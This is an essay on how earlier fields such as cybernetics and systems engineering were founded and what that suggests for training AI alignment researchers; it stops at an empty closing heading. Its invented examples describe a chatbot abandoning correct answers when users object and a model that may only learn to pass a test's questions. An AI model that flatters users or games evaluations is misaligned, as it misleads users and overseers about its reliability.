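# Attempts to found new engineering disciplines and what they teach about training alignment researchers

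## What founding a discipline involves and how to tell whether it worked

A discipline is a field with its own subject, methods and standards, whose members train their successors. Many disciplines split off gradually from older ones, but several times in the twentieth century small groups set out to found one. They went about it in much the same way, by writing courses, opening institutes, starting societies and journals, and finding funders. Cybernetics, systems engineering, safety engineering and bioethics all exist at least partly because of such efforts.

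Researchers and funders are now attempting something similar for AI alignment. They run courses and pay newcomers to do short research projects under experienced people, hoping to produce more researchers who can do the work well. Whether they can learn from the older attempts depends on what founding a discipline involves and on what counts as success, which is not obvious.

### What alignment researchers do

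Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry behind it, which is older than the field, to a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, that people should make sure the purpose they put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". The paper also repeats a common division of the work into forward alignment (training systems to behave as intended) and backward alignment (evaluating and governing the trained systems).

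Definitions of alignment often mention an AI system's goals or values. Researchers mostly study behaviour, however, because scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out. The working definition is therefore "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

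An invented example shows what the work is like. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, gives up correct answers too easily when a user disagrees. On Monday she collects 500 factual questions that the model answers correctly and writes an objection to each answer. On Tuesday she runs the test, and the model switches to a wrong answer 150 times, or 30%. On Wednesday she reads the conversations and removes 100 questions that have two defensible answers, since switching on those was reasonable. On the remaining 400, the model switches 100 times, or 25%. On Thursday she checks whether the model changes answers anyway by asking each of the 400 questions twice without objecting, and 20 answers change. The objections therefore account for about 20 percentage points, compared with the 30 she first measured. On Friday she and her supervisor argue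 about whether to measure the flaw more finely or try to train it out. If they try to train it out, she will also have to check that the model still admits mistakes.

The arithmetic is easy, and the week's value came from noticing the ambiguous questions, thinking of the second comparison and deciding whether the flaw deserved another month. Alignment researchers call this research judgement, or often "research taste", meaning the ability to choose promising questions, scope them and tell good work from bad. It is the skill they most want newcomers to acquire, but it is hard to write down.

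They also do not fully agree on what the newcomers should work on. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that people who use the phrase often disagree about what they are trying to align, as well as about which properties it should have. On one conception it describes, an AI system is aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it. The project above would then be ordinary product improvement, and it would be unclear why it needs its own field. The field is young enough for such questions to be open. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) still described AI safety as a nascent community with no independent conference, only workshops and panels at the large machine learning meetings.

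### Disciplines, professions and patrons

Zheng (2025), in *AI Education in Higher Education*, lists what a discipline needs beyond a topic that interests many people: an agreed set of problems, shared methods and standards of evidence, a community that upholds them, institutions such as departments and societies, and some boundary around what belongs to the field. On this account, a discipline lasts because its members codify what they know and teach it to the next generation. New results that never reach a curriculum do not change the field's mainstream. A field's body of knowledge is the written, agreed content that a trained member is expected to know.

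Zheng, a statistician, offers a conceptual sketch without data. The classic source of evidence on how a new discipline starts is *Social factors in the origins of a new science* (Ben-David and Collins, 1966), a study of psychology in Germany, France, Britain and the United States. Ideas for a scientific psychology had long existed in more than one country, but Ben-David and Collins argued that only people in Germany had a reason to make a new kind of career out of them. Physiology had more prestige there than philosophy but fewer openings, because the men who took its new chairs in the 1850s and 1860s held them for decades. Wilhelm Wundt, a physiologist, spent seventeen years as a junior lecturer, failed to get the physiology chair at Heidelberg in 1871, and moved into philosophy, which he proposed to rebuild on experiments. Ben-David and Collins used the term "role hybridization" for cases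 like this, in which a person carries the methods of a high-status job into a lower-status one and makes a new job out of the two. They claimed that, in general, a new idea needs a new occupational role to keep growing.

"Social Factors in the Origins of a New Science: The Case of Psychology" counts someone as a founder of psychology only if they had not studied under a psychologist but had pupils who became psychologists. Someone who had the ideas but no such pupils is a forerunner. By this rule, Gustav Fechner was a forerunner, even though he brought experimental measurement into the study of sensation before Wundt. Only five people in the German-speaking universities were founders.

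A profession differs slightly from a discipline because it is defined by its control over a kind of work. The standard account is the sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988). A review, also titled *The system of professions*, explains that in his theory professions compete for jurisdiction, a group's recognised right to handle a kind of problem. Psychotherapists took over some of the clergy's work in this way, while lawyers and accountants negotiated a division of theirs. Abbott thinks abstract knowledge makes an occupation a profession, rather than licences or ethics codes. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *The professions as an object of study* (2008), he remarks that beauticians can get licences and estate agents can write ethics codes. A group with abstract knowledge can redefine its problems and take on new ones, as medicine did with alcoholism and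 obesity.

By this standard, alignment researchers can claim some abstract knowledge but little jurisdiction. If the chatbot in the example above gives in to users, the company's product engineers may well think the problem is theirs to solve.

Founders usually have to fight for their place, so Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, modeled new fields on social movements. They proposed that such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the direction of their field, and more likely to succeed when it can get money and jobs, has places such as laboratories and conferences where members can meet possible recruits, and puts its ideas in terms that matter to people already working in nearby areas. The money often comes from a patron, a funder the young field depends on.

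Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that "general theory" is too grand a name for some generalisations about helpful conditions, which explain little about how particular institutions or funding sources had their effects in particular cases. This seems right. A would-be founder who knows only that "resources" help has almost no idea what to buy, which is a reason to examine the curriculum, posts, funding and rules of a new field separately.

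### The four fields

The dates below are approximate, and each marker is only one of several that a historian might choose.

| Field | Founding period | An early marker | What its members work on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | 1940s and 1950s | Wiener's book *Cybernetics*, 1948 | Feedback and control in machines and living things |
| Systems engineering | 1940s and 1950s | Goode and Machol's textbook *System Engineering*, 1957 | Getting the parts of a large technical project to work together |
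| Safety engineering | 1960s, for its system safety branch | A US military standard for system safety, 1969 | Preventing accidents |
| Bioethics | Late 1960s and 1970s | The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, 1971 | Ethical questions in medicine and biological research |

System safety, the branch of safety engineering closest to alignment, looks for hazards in a whole system at the design stage, before accidents happen.

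Unlike the three engineering fields, bioethics does not involve designing or building anything. It belongs in the comparison partly because it was clearly founded on purpose, with institutes, courses, a journal and foundation money within a few years. The better reason is that it raises the question of who should have authority over a field's work more sharply than the engineering fields do. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, produced *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) to learn how young fields grow. The report treats the rise of bioethics as a transfer of authority over medical ethics from doctors to outsiders, in large part because doctors had neglected the subject. Alignment researchers are also asking for a say over work that another, much larger group already does. The parallel is loose, because many of them are employees of the companies whose systems they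 study, while the early bioethicists were mostly theologians and philosophers looking at medicine from outside.

### A test of durable expertise

Counting departments or graduates is the easy way to judge whether a founding worked. It mostly measures size. Durable expertise is a more demanding standard, with three parts:

1. The field trains its own successors.
2. It survives the loss of its founders and its first patron.
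3. Trained people do the work better than untrained people.

The first part is close to Ben-David and Collins's rule about pupils. It requires a second generation that teaches a third, so it matters where the pupils go. *Academic Politics in the History of Science* (1980), a history of experimental psychology in Germany, follows the seventeen assistants Wundt had had by 1909. Five ended up teaching at his own university, Leipzig, and four abroad. Only three got permanent posts at other German-speaking universities, and the rest apparently did not go into psychology. A respectable number therefore became teachers, but the discipline spread rather slowly within Germany.

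Nobody can know whether a young field has succeeded while its first patron is still funding it. One can only look for signs, such as whether other people have started paying for the field's graduates or research.

The third part is checking whether the field's members do good work. Sociologists deliberately leave this out of their theories, which explain how a field gains prestige and stability. Frickel told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, that scientists are largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science, and that the winning ideas are those whose champions organise support for them. If he is even partly right, a flourishing field is weak evidence that its training works, and one has to check the work itself. This is difficult because the people who get into a training programme were probably better than average before they arrived. A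 fair comparison needs untrained people of similar ability, the same task, and a grader who does not know whose work is whose.

A field can pass the first two parts of the test and fail the third. In an invented example, an engineer announces that a trained ear can find cracks in an iron bridge from the sound a girder makes when struck with a hammer. A railway pays for a school, and its graduates open schools of their own. By the time the engineer dies and the railway loses interest, the law requires a certified listener at every bridge inspection, so the field has easily passed the first two parts. Then, in a blind trial on girders with known cracks, certified listeners find six in ten, and so do railway ticket clerks with the same hammers and no training. The field fails the third part after perhaps forty years of apparent success.

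The reverse could also happen. A rival workshop teaches people to find nine out of ten cracks, but none of its pupils ever teaches anyone else, and the skill disappears when the sponsor stops paying. This second field was more useful than the first while it lasted, but a head count would have ranked it far lower.

### What case histories can show

Four cases, plus a few others for comparison, are too few for statistics. They also aren't a random sample, since all are fields that people remember and that have archives and historians. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it chose the cases in its own study largely because they resembled the young field of AI risk research and had useful sources available. A field that folded after three conferences leaves few sources, though its founders may have done everything that the founders of bioethics did.

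Deliberately studying failures helps somewhat. Frickel and Gross used negative cases as well as positive ones, and Open Philanthropy looked at cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, both of which grew very slowly. But these failures are famous enough to have a literature, and studying them doesn't show how many attempts there were in total. Without that number, no one can say how often a given method works.

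There are no controls either. Open Philanthropy had the impression that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early philanthropic funders, but added that this is hard to know for sure. Ben-David and Collins came closest to a controlled comparison by studying psychology in four countries, but their result is weaker than it looks. *Academic Politics in the History of Science* considers it very doubtful that their explanation holds for anyone besides Wundt. One of their supporting figures also counts against it. As a sign of the weakness of French psychology, Ben-David and Collins note that 70% of the psychology journals founded in France between 1850 and 1950 closed, against 50% in the United States. The figure for Britain, which had also failed to start the new science, was 21%, the lowest of the four countries.

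Frickel himself told Muehlhauser that the case study method, by design, does not produce generalisable knowledge. That may slightly understate its value, because a single case can refute the claim that some measure is enough by itself. If a field had departments and lost them, for example, then having departments does not guarantee survival. A well-documented case can also show how something happened step by step, such as how a rule created jobs and those jobs created demand for courses. One can then ask whether alignment has any equivalent of the first step. A single case cannot, however, show how likely an outcome is. If several dissimilar fields ran into trouble at the same point for the same traceable reason, that would be stronger evidence than any one history, though still well short of a measured effect.

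## Agreeing on a subject: why cybernetics spread its ideas but lost its departments

Cybernetics began with most of the advantages a new discipline could have. Several of the best-known scientists of the 1940s took part, a foundation paid for their meetings, Norbert Wiener's book became a bestseller, and the American military later paid for a laboratory. Engineers, biologists, sociologists and family therapists all took up its ideas. Yet according to *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008), the few programmes that American universities opened under its name usually closed when their founders retired or died. Umpleby trained at Illinois, the field's main American centre, and later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics, so he has little reason to exaggerate the programmes' failure.

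### Feedback in guns and hands

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback. A system with feedback measures the result of its own action and uses the measurement to correct what it does next, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating off in a warm room.

Wiener came to the idea through work on anti-aircraft guns. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, in 1942 he was working with spotlights in a dark classroom at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One light moved automatically and a person steered another after it, to model a fighter pilot taking evasive action. Wiener wanted the mathematics for a gun that could correct its aim as the pilot dodged. He never got it to work, but he became convinced that feedback should have its own science.

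A simplified gun shows why. It starts out pointing 16 degrees away from a stationary target. Once a second, a device measures the error and turns the gun back by *k* times that error. If *k* is 0.5, the error shrinks from 16 degrees to 8, 4, 2 and 1. If *k* is 1.5, the gun overshoots every time but still settles, with errors of 16, −8, 4, −2 and 1. If *k* is 2.5, the gun swings more and more wildly, with errors of 16, −24, 36 and −54. Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − *k*, so the gun settles only if *k* is between 0 and 2.

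This arithmetic does not depend on what the gun is made of. In a 1943 paper with the engineer Julian Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener compared a machine with badly adjusted feedback to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further and further off course until the water spills. If the same mathematics described both failures, engineers and physiologists had a subject in common.

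### From the Macy conferences to a society

The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation paid for conferences in New York between 1946 and 1953 on "circular causal and feedback mechanisms". Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, chaired them and chose the participants. After Wiener published *Cybernetics* in 1948, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist newly arrived from Vienna, suggested adding its title to the conferences' name. By 1949 the participants included psychiatrists, electrical engineers, zoologists, ethnologists and philosophers.

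The participants had trouble understanding each other. Umpleby's *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch* reports that the first five meetings produced conflicts and hurt feelings, and that McCulloch concluded that scientists outside their own field must be addressed as laypeople. Later meetings were not much calmer. When the psychiatrist Ross Ashby presented his model of how organisms keep themselves stable, Bigelow said that it might be a beautiful replica of something, "but heaven only knows what". A discussion of whether the brain is digital turned into one about what "digital" meant, which ended only when the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that everyone use the words as best they could.

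According to Umpleby's *ASC History*, a group in Washington began meeting every month in the late 1950s to talk about cybernetics. The group appointed a steering committee in 1962 and founded the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964, eleven years after the last conference. The Cold War was part of the motive. The Soviet government was spending generously on cybernetics in the hope of using it to run a planned economy, and some American officials feared a "cybernetics gap". The Los Angeles Review of Books credits the CIA with organising the society, while Umpleby names one CIA employee among several founders, alongside people from the Atomic Energy Commission, IBM and the computer maker Univac. He gives no university affiliation for any of them. The founders got a grant for a journal, but they were in no position to create a degree or hire a professor.

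### The laboratory at Illinois

Von Foerster opened the Biological Computer Laboratory on 1 January 1958, inside the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. According to *A Brief History of the BCL* (Müller, 2000), the laboratory had no curriculum and almost no teaching duties for its first ten years. Students learned by doing paid work on research projects. Many newcomers to alignment now learn in roughly the same way.

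This produced plenty of research. More than a hundred people wrote for the laboratory, and its members built devices such as the Numarete, which counted the objects in front of it with a network of artificial neurons working in parallel. But it did not give them a common way of working. Humberto Maturana, a Chilean biologist who spent time there, could not remember anything like a laboratory meeting. He said that von Foerster could follow every group's work, but the groups could not all follow each other's.

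The military paid for most of it. Of the 25 grants and contracts in Müller's list of sponsors, 17 came from the armed forces, 15 of them from the Air Force. Then Congress put a condition on the defence budget for fiscal 1970. Section 203, better known as the Mansfield Amendment, limited military research money to projects clearly related to military needs. Von Foerster said honestly that his research on cognition had no military application, and this cost him funding. The House of Representatives voted within months to drop the restriction for the following year. Meanwhile, Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) reported that the Defense Department was going beyond what the law required and stopping some projects that ran on money left over from earlier years.

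The amendment probably gets too much of the blame. The Air Force continued to fund one of the laboratory's projects until September 1972, and the loss of two officials hurt at least as much. Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson had backed this kind of research from the Air Force's directorate of information sciences until around the end of 1969, when the Air Force pushed them out and dissolved the directorate. Ernst von Glasersfeld, quoted in Müller's *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, said the same office had promised to renew his contract at the University of Georgia with more money. He had three employees when he got a telegram on 6 January saying that there was no money.

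Von Foerster spent the next few years writing proposals. In 1972 the laboratory asked the National Science Foundation for $917,841 over four years and the Air Force for $99,906, and got neither. By that August he was paying its running costs himself, including the cost of its one remaining assistant. The last grant came from POINT, a San Francisco foundation he had asked for $16,000. In the summer of 1974 he told the head of his department that he was retiring and, according to his wife, heard a sigh of relief. The laboratory shut down completely two years later. According to one account that Müller cites, nobody at the university remembered it ten years after that.

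### Why nothing replaced it

Müller attributes the laboratory's decline to "a lack of funding only". Funding certainly determined when the laboratory closed, but it explains less well why cybernetics had nowhere else to go, because many other fields lost the same military funding. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) finds that US military funding for university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and that universities lost scientists and produced fewer PhDs and less research as a result. The physical sciences and engineering had depended on this money more than most fields, yet universities kept their physics and engineering departments.

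Von Foerster still had a professorship, but it was in electrical engineering. By 1973 he had to choose between leaving and teaching courses he didn't want to teach, such as E.E. 101. Illinois would need someone to teach circuits no matter who was paying for research, but it had no degree that required cybernetics.

The lack of an agreed subject also made funding harder to get. When the laboratory applied for grants, the reviewers seem to have come from other disciplines, and each judged the proposal by the standards of his own. One who knew the physiology of perception thought the proposed machines could not cope with the known range of human cognition. A computer expert wanted a different programming language. Another reviewer, apparently close to the artificial intelligence group at MIT, found the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". These objections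 may all have been right, but an established discipline would have supplied at least some reviewers who shared the applicants' idea of a good question.

Umpleby's explanation is that "there was never agreement on fundamentals". He counts about four research traditions that came out of the original group. One became computer science, AI and robotics, and another became part of electrical engineering. McCulloch's followers studied the brain and the observer, while Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead took the ideas into anthropology, psychology and family therapy. Ronald Kline reaches a similar verdict in his history *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015). As Issues in Science and Technology's *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* summarises it, cybernetics suffered from being too many things at once, including a field of study, a worldview, a fad and a theory of automation.

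Cybernetics did, however, have something to teach. Ashby had published a respected textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, in 1956, and the rule for the gun above would fit into a first lecture. But an engineering course could also teach the mathematics of feedback, and a physiology course could cover an experiment on nerve cells. A department of cybernetics could add only the claim that all these things belonged together, which came with no method of its own. The laboratory's members did eventually compile their definitions and main articles for a course called "Cybernetics of Cybernetics", which they taught in 1973 and 1974, as the money ran out.

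Artificial intelligence was the obvious competitor. According to Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the term in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. In a book review reproduced in SysCoI's *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* (2024), he later wrote that he invented it partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought the field's concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having "to accept Norbert Wiener as a guru or having to argue with him". *What’s in a name?* (Mishra, 2024) adds that McCarthy feared Wiener might dominate the meeting if it used the name cybernetics.

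According to Umpleby, people interested in intelligent machines had two strategies. They could program a computer to follow a procedure that a person had worked out, or they could build a large network that learned from its surroundings. Nobody then knew how to build such a network, so the people drawn to AI chose the first strategy, which gave them something definite to build, such as a program that played checkers. The cyberneticians kept working on networks and self-organisation. AI researchers later returned to learning networks, and today's language models descend from them. So the cyberneticians were pursuing the better technical idea when they lost the competition for students and money. Asaro, who has also written on the Illinois laboratory, attributes the split between cybernetics and its rivals partly to struggles over funding and partly to the process of forming disciplines.

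The quarrels among founders explain less. Wiener broke off relations with McCulloch in 1951, apparently over a private matter, and the group lost its most famous member. The Illinois laboratory nevertheless opened seven years later and did well for a decade. Later disputes did more measurable damage to the American Society for Cybernetics. Its officers fought with the publisher of their journal and lost in arbitration. Another conflict produced a rival association in Philadelphia, and the society held no meetings in the late 1970s. After the two groups reunited, membership usually stayed below 400. In 1987 the members finally agreed on a subject. They decided to concentrate almost entirely on "second-order cybernetics", von Foerster's programme for including the observer in the science. The decision drove most of the other members away, and membership dropped to about 100.

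Developments abroad offer a rough test. British cybernetics never had a rich patron to lose. The Ratio Club, a group of scientists who met over beer in the basement of a London hospital from 1949, barred professors from joining and turned down a proposal for a journal. Yet in the 1990s the University of Reading still had a Department of Cybernetics, which taught undergraduates control engineering and robotics. Soviet officials had once condemned cybernetics as a "bourgeois science", but in 1970 Moscow State University opened a Faculty of Computational Mathematics and Cybernetics, which remained open after the Soviet Union dissolved.

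In both Britain and the Soviet Union, the name lasted where universities attached it to a definite technical curriculum. In Moscow that curriculum included much of what Americans were teaching as computer science, so cybernetics and its supposed competitor shared a faculty. This fits the view that cybernetics in the United States lacked a body of teaching that no other department already had, but does not prove it. The Soviet state could keep a faculty open for its own reasons, and the two surviving programmes are not evidence about any British or Soviet ones that closed. The name has since returned to teaching elsewhere, most visibly in Canberra.

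### Early fame

According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, Kline also suggests that cybernetics was hurt partly by its own success. Words such as "feedback" and "information" entered everyday speech, while the field's links with science fiction and the counterculture put off some scholars. This raises the question of whether a young field does better to avoid publicity.

Luke Muehlhauser looked at two more extreme cases in the Open Philanthropy study, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics is preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build almost anything, atom by atom, with tiny machines called assemblers. Advocates of both wrote for the public before they had done much technical work. They were also dismissive of the cryobiologists and chemists, respectively, whose work was closest to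 theirs and whom they most needed to recruit.

According to one cryonicist, whose account Muehlhauser warns may be biased, cryobiologists changed their societies' bylaws to keep cryonics supporters out. They also threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. By 2017, about fifty years after cryonics began to be practised, companies had preserved only about 250 people. In nanotechnology, the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had created the field, and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

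Muehlhauser is very unsure that bad manners and publicity caused any of this. He says the fields may have grown slowly just because their main claims are of doubtful feasibility. That seems the likelier explanation, though insulting potential recruits is a bad idea either way. Cryonics would have had no revived patients to show even if its advocates had been polite. The history of cybernetics also supports this explanation, since Wiener was famous by 1950 and the Illinois laboratory still found generous sponsors for more than a decade. Publicity is probably most harmful to a field that has nothing else to offer neighbouring fields.

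### How far alignment researchers agree

Alignment researchers have agreed more easily on the wording of their problem than on its content. Almost anyone could accept the *Singapore Consensus* definition, that AI should behave as intended, but it leaves open whose intention counts when the developer and the user want different things, and how to weigh harm to a third person neither had in mind. The 2026 paper on competing technical priorities describes disagreements that cyberneticians would have recognised. Umpleby reports that their definitions of cybernetics ranged from a general theory of regulation to the art of constructing defensible metaphors.

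Alignment researchers have much stronger shared methods than the cyberneticians had. An anthropologist and a neurophysiologist at the Macy conferences had no experiment that both could run, whereas two alignment researchers who disagree about almost everything can often test the same language model and check each other's results. Some alignment work is mathematical or philosophical and falls outside these methods, but the shared experiments give a teacher a lot of material to start with.

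They agree less on what counts as progress. The invented chatbot from earlier gave up correct answers about 20 times in 100 because a user objected. Suppose further training cuts that to 5. One researcher calls this progress because the system now does more of what its users want. Another accepts the measurement but suspects that the model has only learned to stand firm on questions like the ones in the test. She wants to know what changed inside the model before she calls it an advance in alignment. A third experiment might show whether she is right about this model, but whoever marks students' projects would still have to decide how much an explanation should count compared with a better score.

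There is a case for leaving some of this open. The founders of AI agreed early on a method and built a discipline around it, but a method they had passed over eventually did best. Luckily, their institutions lasted long enough to change course. If alignment researchers wrote today's favourite techniques into a fixed curriculum, they could make the same mistake with less time to correct it. An agreed list of questions and standards of evidence would be safer to teach than a list of techniques, though harder to write.

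If alignment fails to become a discipline, the history of cybernetics suggests that other fields will most likely absorb it. Machine learning departments could take over the parts with settled methods, as electrical engineers took over feedback. That might be fine, since control engineers kept the mathematics and improved it, and nobody who needs a stable autopilot is worse off for the lack of a cybernetics department. The danger is losing skills that machine learning departments have no reason of their own to teach. Students in a machine learning course will learn how to bring a test result down from 20 to 5, but they may not learn to ask whether the test still measures anything unless the person who writes the course includes it.

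## Turning working practice into a curriculum: systems engineering

Unlike cybernetics, systems engineering began with practice rather than theory. People at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research organisation of the American telephone system, did it for a living before any university taught it, and its first textbook said it had no general theory. Universities still award degrees in it, and it now has a professional society, several handbooks and an international standard.

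Accounts differ on when the term "systems engineering" first appeared. Buede (2000), in *(Brief) History of Systems Engineering*, places it at Bell Labs in the early 1940s. Cloutier and Pennotti, in *A Brief History of Systems Engineering*, know of no use before March 1950, when Mervin Kelly, Bell Labs' executive vice president, explained to the Royal Society in London how Bell organised its work. Kelly ranked the systems engineering department level with research and development. Its engineers used what the researchers had learned to decide which new telephone services to develop, what each should achieve and cost, and roughly how to build it. Much of the job was therefore choosing and scoping projects, which is close to what alignment researchers mean by research judgement.

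### From Bell Labs to the classroom

In 1950 a Mr Gilman, Bell's director of systems engineering, taught a course on the subject at MIT, where students could put questions to someone who did the work. According to Buede, Arthur Hall, who also worked at Bell and later taught at MIT, considered this the first attempt to teach systems engineering in its modern form.

Goode and Machol published the first systems engineering textbook in 1957. "This book develops no general theory," they wrote, offering "experience, the parts and the pieces" instead. A year earlier, Kenneth Schlager of General Motors had observed that engineers had no commonly agreed definition of systems engineering. They were about as confused about their subject as cyberneticians were about theirs. But Schlager also noticed that companies were setting up systems engineering groups on the same level as their electrical and mechanical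 design groups, so graduates could get jobs in the field before anyone had settled its definition.

Hall's *A Methodology for Systems Engineering* (1962) gave teachers an order of work in five phases. Engineers first survey the possible projects and plan a programme. They then explore one problem by defining it, setting objectives, inventing several possible systems, analysing them, picking the best and explaining the choice to others. The third phase repeats the second in more detail. In the fourth, engineers develop, combine and test the parts, and in the fifth they keep improving the system while people use it. The sequence is teachable because a student can practise it on a small problem, but it is much less helpful on how to recognise the best system.

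### A department in Arizona

The first university department of systems engineering came out of a 1958 conversation at the University of Arizona. Wayne Wymore, a mathematician who ran the university's computing laboratory, recounts it in *Systems Science and Systems Engineering* (Wymore, 2004). The dean of engineering, Thomas Martin, came to his office after a conference on engineering education and said that engineers could no longer just design "boxes" such as computers and expect them to fit into larger systems. They had to start from what the whole system must do and derive each part's specification from that. Martin then announced that Arizona would have a Department of Systems Engineering and that Wymore would head it. Wymore reconstructed the speech 46 years later, and by his own account he was barely listening until the announcement.

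Wymore had to fight "pitched political battles" before the other engineering departments would accept the new one. Elsewhere in academia, people who liked the idea told him they already taught it in control or industrial engineering. He thought they did not, at least not to his satisfaction. The university's obituary of him, *UA Systems Engineering Pioneer Dies at 84* (2011), says the department opened in 1960, while the department's *About SIE* page says 1961.

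The curriculum had seven areas: statistics and probability, optimisation and operations research, computing and numerical methods, the mathematical theory of systems, human factors, mathematics for engineers, and the economics of engineering. Other departments could have taught nearly all of this, with the obvious exception of the theory of systems, which Wymore was largely writing himself. So on paper, the degree was open to the same objection as cybernetics, that it collected other people's subjects under a new name.

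Wymore had never practised systems engineering, but organisations outside the university already claimed to be doing it, and he could go and watch them. He spent most university holidays as a consultant to companies and government bodies, leaving each one when he felt he had little more to learn there. During the academic year he developed methods for the problems he had seen, and he and his students tried them out, unpaid, on design problems around Tucson. The students got a syllabus and also some supervised practice, much as apprentices do.

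On Friday evenings the graduate students met at Wymore's house and argued about definitions, including whether a rock is a system. One side said that a rock just sits there, and the other replied that it responds to weather by eroding. Participants in the Macy conferences had reached a similar impasse over the word "digital" and moved on. Wymore concluded that everyone had their own notion of a system, and in 1967 he published a book that defined the term using set theory.

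The old objection lingered. Whenever the department submitted its undergraduate degree for accreditation, the accreditors asked whether it wanted an inspector from control engineering or industrial engineering. The degree did get full accreditation, and Arizona still awards bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in systems engineering. The department is now called Systems and Industrial Engineering, so a neighbouring field has partly absorbed it, but this is a much better result than the one at Illinois.

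### What got written down at Lockheed

For about thirty years, systems engineers worked informally. Cloutier and Pennotti describe them as people who knew their own application, such as telephones or missiles, very well and thought about the whole system as they designed it. The US Air Force issued the first formal process, a military standard called MIL-STD-499, in July 1969. The first Moon landing, the field's most famous success, took place that same month and so did not rely on the standard.

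In the spring of 1969, George Viehmeyer, the lead systems engineer on Lockheed's C-5A military cargo plane, asked Wymore to spend the summer studying how the project did systems engineering. The company had to follow a written process, and Viehmeyer's staff were still filling in its forms when three prototypes already stood outside. Wymore remembered the forms as coming from MIL-STD-499 and an earlier Air Force manual, though the manual is the more likely source for most of them because the standard was brand new. Engineers elsewhere in the company said they did not know what the systems people were doing, "but we're designing an airplane".

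The forms required a "functional analysis", and people wrote entries such as "Provide power supply". Viehmeyer asked whose function that was, and what a functional analysis was in the first place.

An experienced engineer would have known that the entry should describe an event and an acceptable result, such as "When the engines stop, the aircraft's instruments stay on for at least thirty minutes." "Provide power supply" only names a piece of equipment. The engineer then divides the requirement between two teams. One must keep the instruments' draw to at most 20 amperes, and the other must provide a battery that holds at least 10 ampere-hours (20 amperes × 0.5 hours). If both teams meet their numbers, the aircraft meets its requirement.

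Wymore and a study group at Lockheed wrote functional analysis down as a rule. It specifies a set of subsystems, the connections between them and a requirement for each subsystem, such that if every subsystem meets its own requirement, the whole system meets the original one. Wymore worked out how to state such a requirement mathematically, as a list of possible input histories and the acceptable output histories for each. He used whole histories because the right response often depends on what came before. For example, an information service should answer the same question differently after it has received new information.

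An engineer can use the rule to reject a bad division of the work, but not to choose between good ones. In the example, 16 amperes and 8 ampere-hours would also satisfy it, and so would many other pairs. The group found that there is more than one way to do a functional analysis in all but the simplest cases. To choose, an engineer has to know whether a bigger battery is easier to get than instruments that draw less current, which team tends to promise too much, and whether anyone needs the full thirty minutes. None of that was on the form, and most of it would be different on the next aircraft.

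Wymore spent decades extending the theory. His 1993 book, *Model-based Systems Engineering*, set out a mathematical framework for stating a design problem, but he acknowledged that it gave no structure for arriving at an actual design. Other early writers had expected theory to have limits like this. Hall's list of traits for the ideal systems engineer included judgement, creativity and skill in human relations. Hendrik Bode of Bell Labs compared the systems engineer to an architect and told Congress in 1967 that many of the ideas involved, such as balance and proportion, "develop best through experience".

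### Chemical engineering's better unit

Chemical engineers had found something easier to teach, the steps that different industries share. A sugar refinery and a salt works, for example, both boil water off a solution. In 1915 the consulting chemist Arthur D. Little called such steps "unit operations", which also include distillation, filtration and drying.

Suppose 1,000 kilograms of solution containing 10% solids go into an evaporator, and the product comes out at 40% solids. The product still contains the original 100 kilograms of solids, so it weighs 250 kilograms, and the evaporator has removed 750 kilograms of water. The calculation is the same for sugar and salt. A student who learns a modest number of operations like evaporation can start work on a plant that her teacher has never seen.

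Hall's phases are just as general, but "pick the best system" comes with no such calculation. The parts of systems engineering that do involve calculations, such as probability and optimisation, mostly belong to other departments too. This may be why the field's later written material is largely processes and checklists.

### A society and a body of knowledge

According to Cloutier and Pennotti, the field's professional society grew out of a need for formally trained systems engineers. Professors and people from industry began meeting in 1989, almost thirty years after Arizona's department opened, and by January 1992 they had incorporated the National Council on Systems Engineering. It later became the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), which certifies individual engineers. Its early participants came from Boeing, IBM, Lockheed and the Air Force as well as from universities,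 a mix of employers and teachers that the founders of the American Society for Cybernetics lacked.

NASA published a systems engineering handbook in 1995, INCOSE followed with its own in 1997, and an international standard came out in 2005. The Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, an online reference work, appeared in 2012, along with a companion curriculum that turns part of it into recommendations for a master's degree.

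In systems engineering, the jobs came first, followed by a course, a textbook, a department, a required process and a society. The agreed body of knowledge came last, about half a century after the department. Alignment researchers evidently do not need to finish codifying their field before they teach it. The history is less reassuring about organisations that enforce a written process on people who don't know what it is for.

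### Does systems engineering improve projects?

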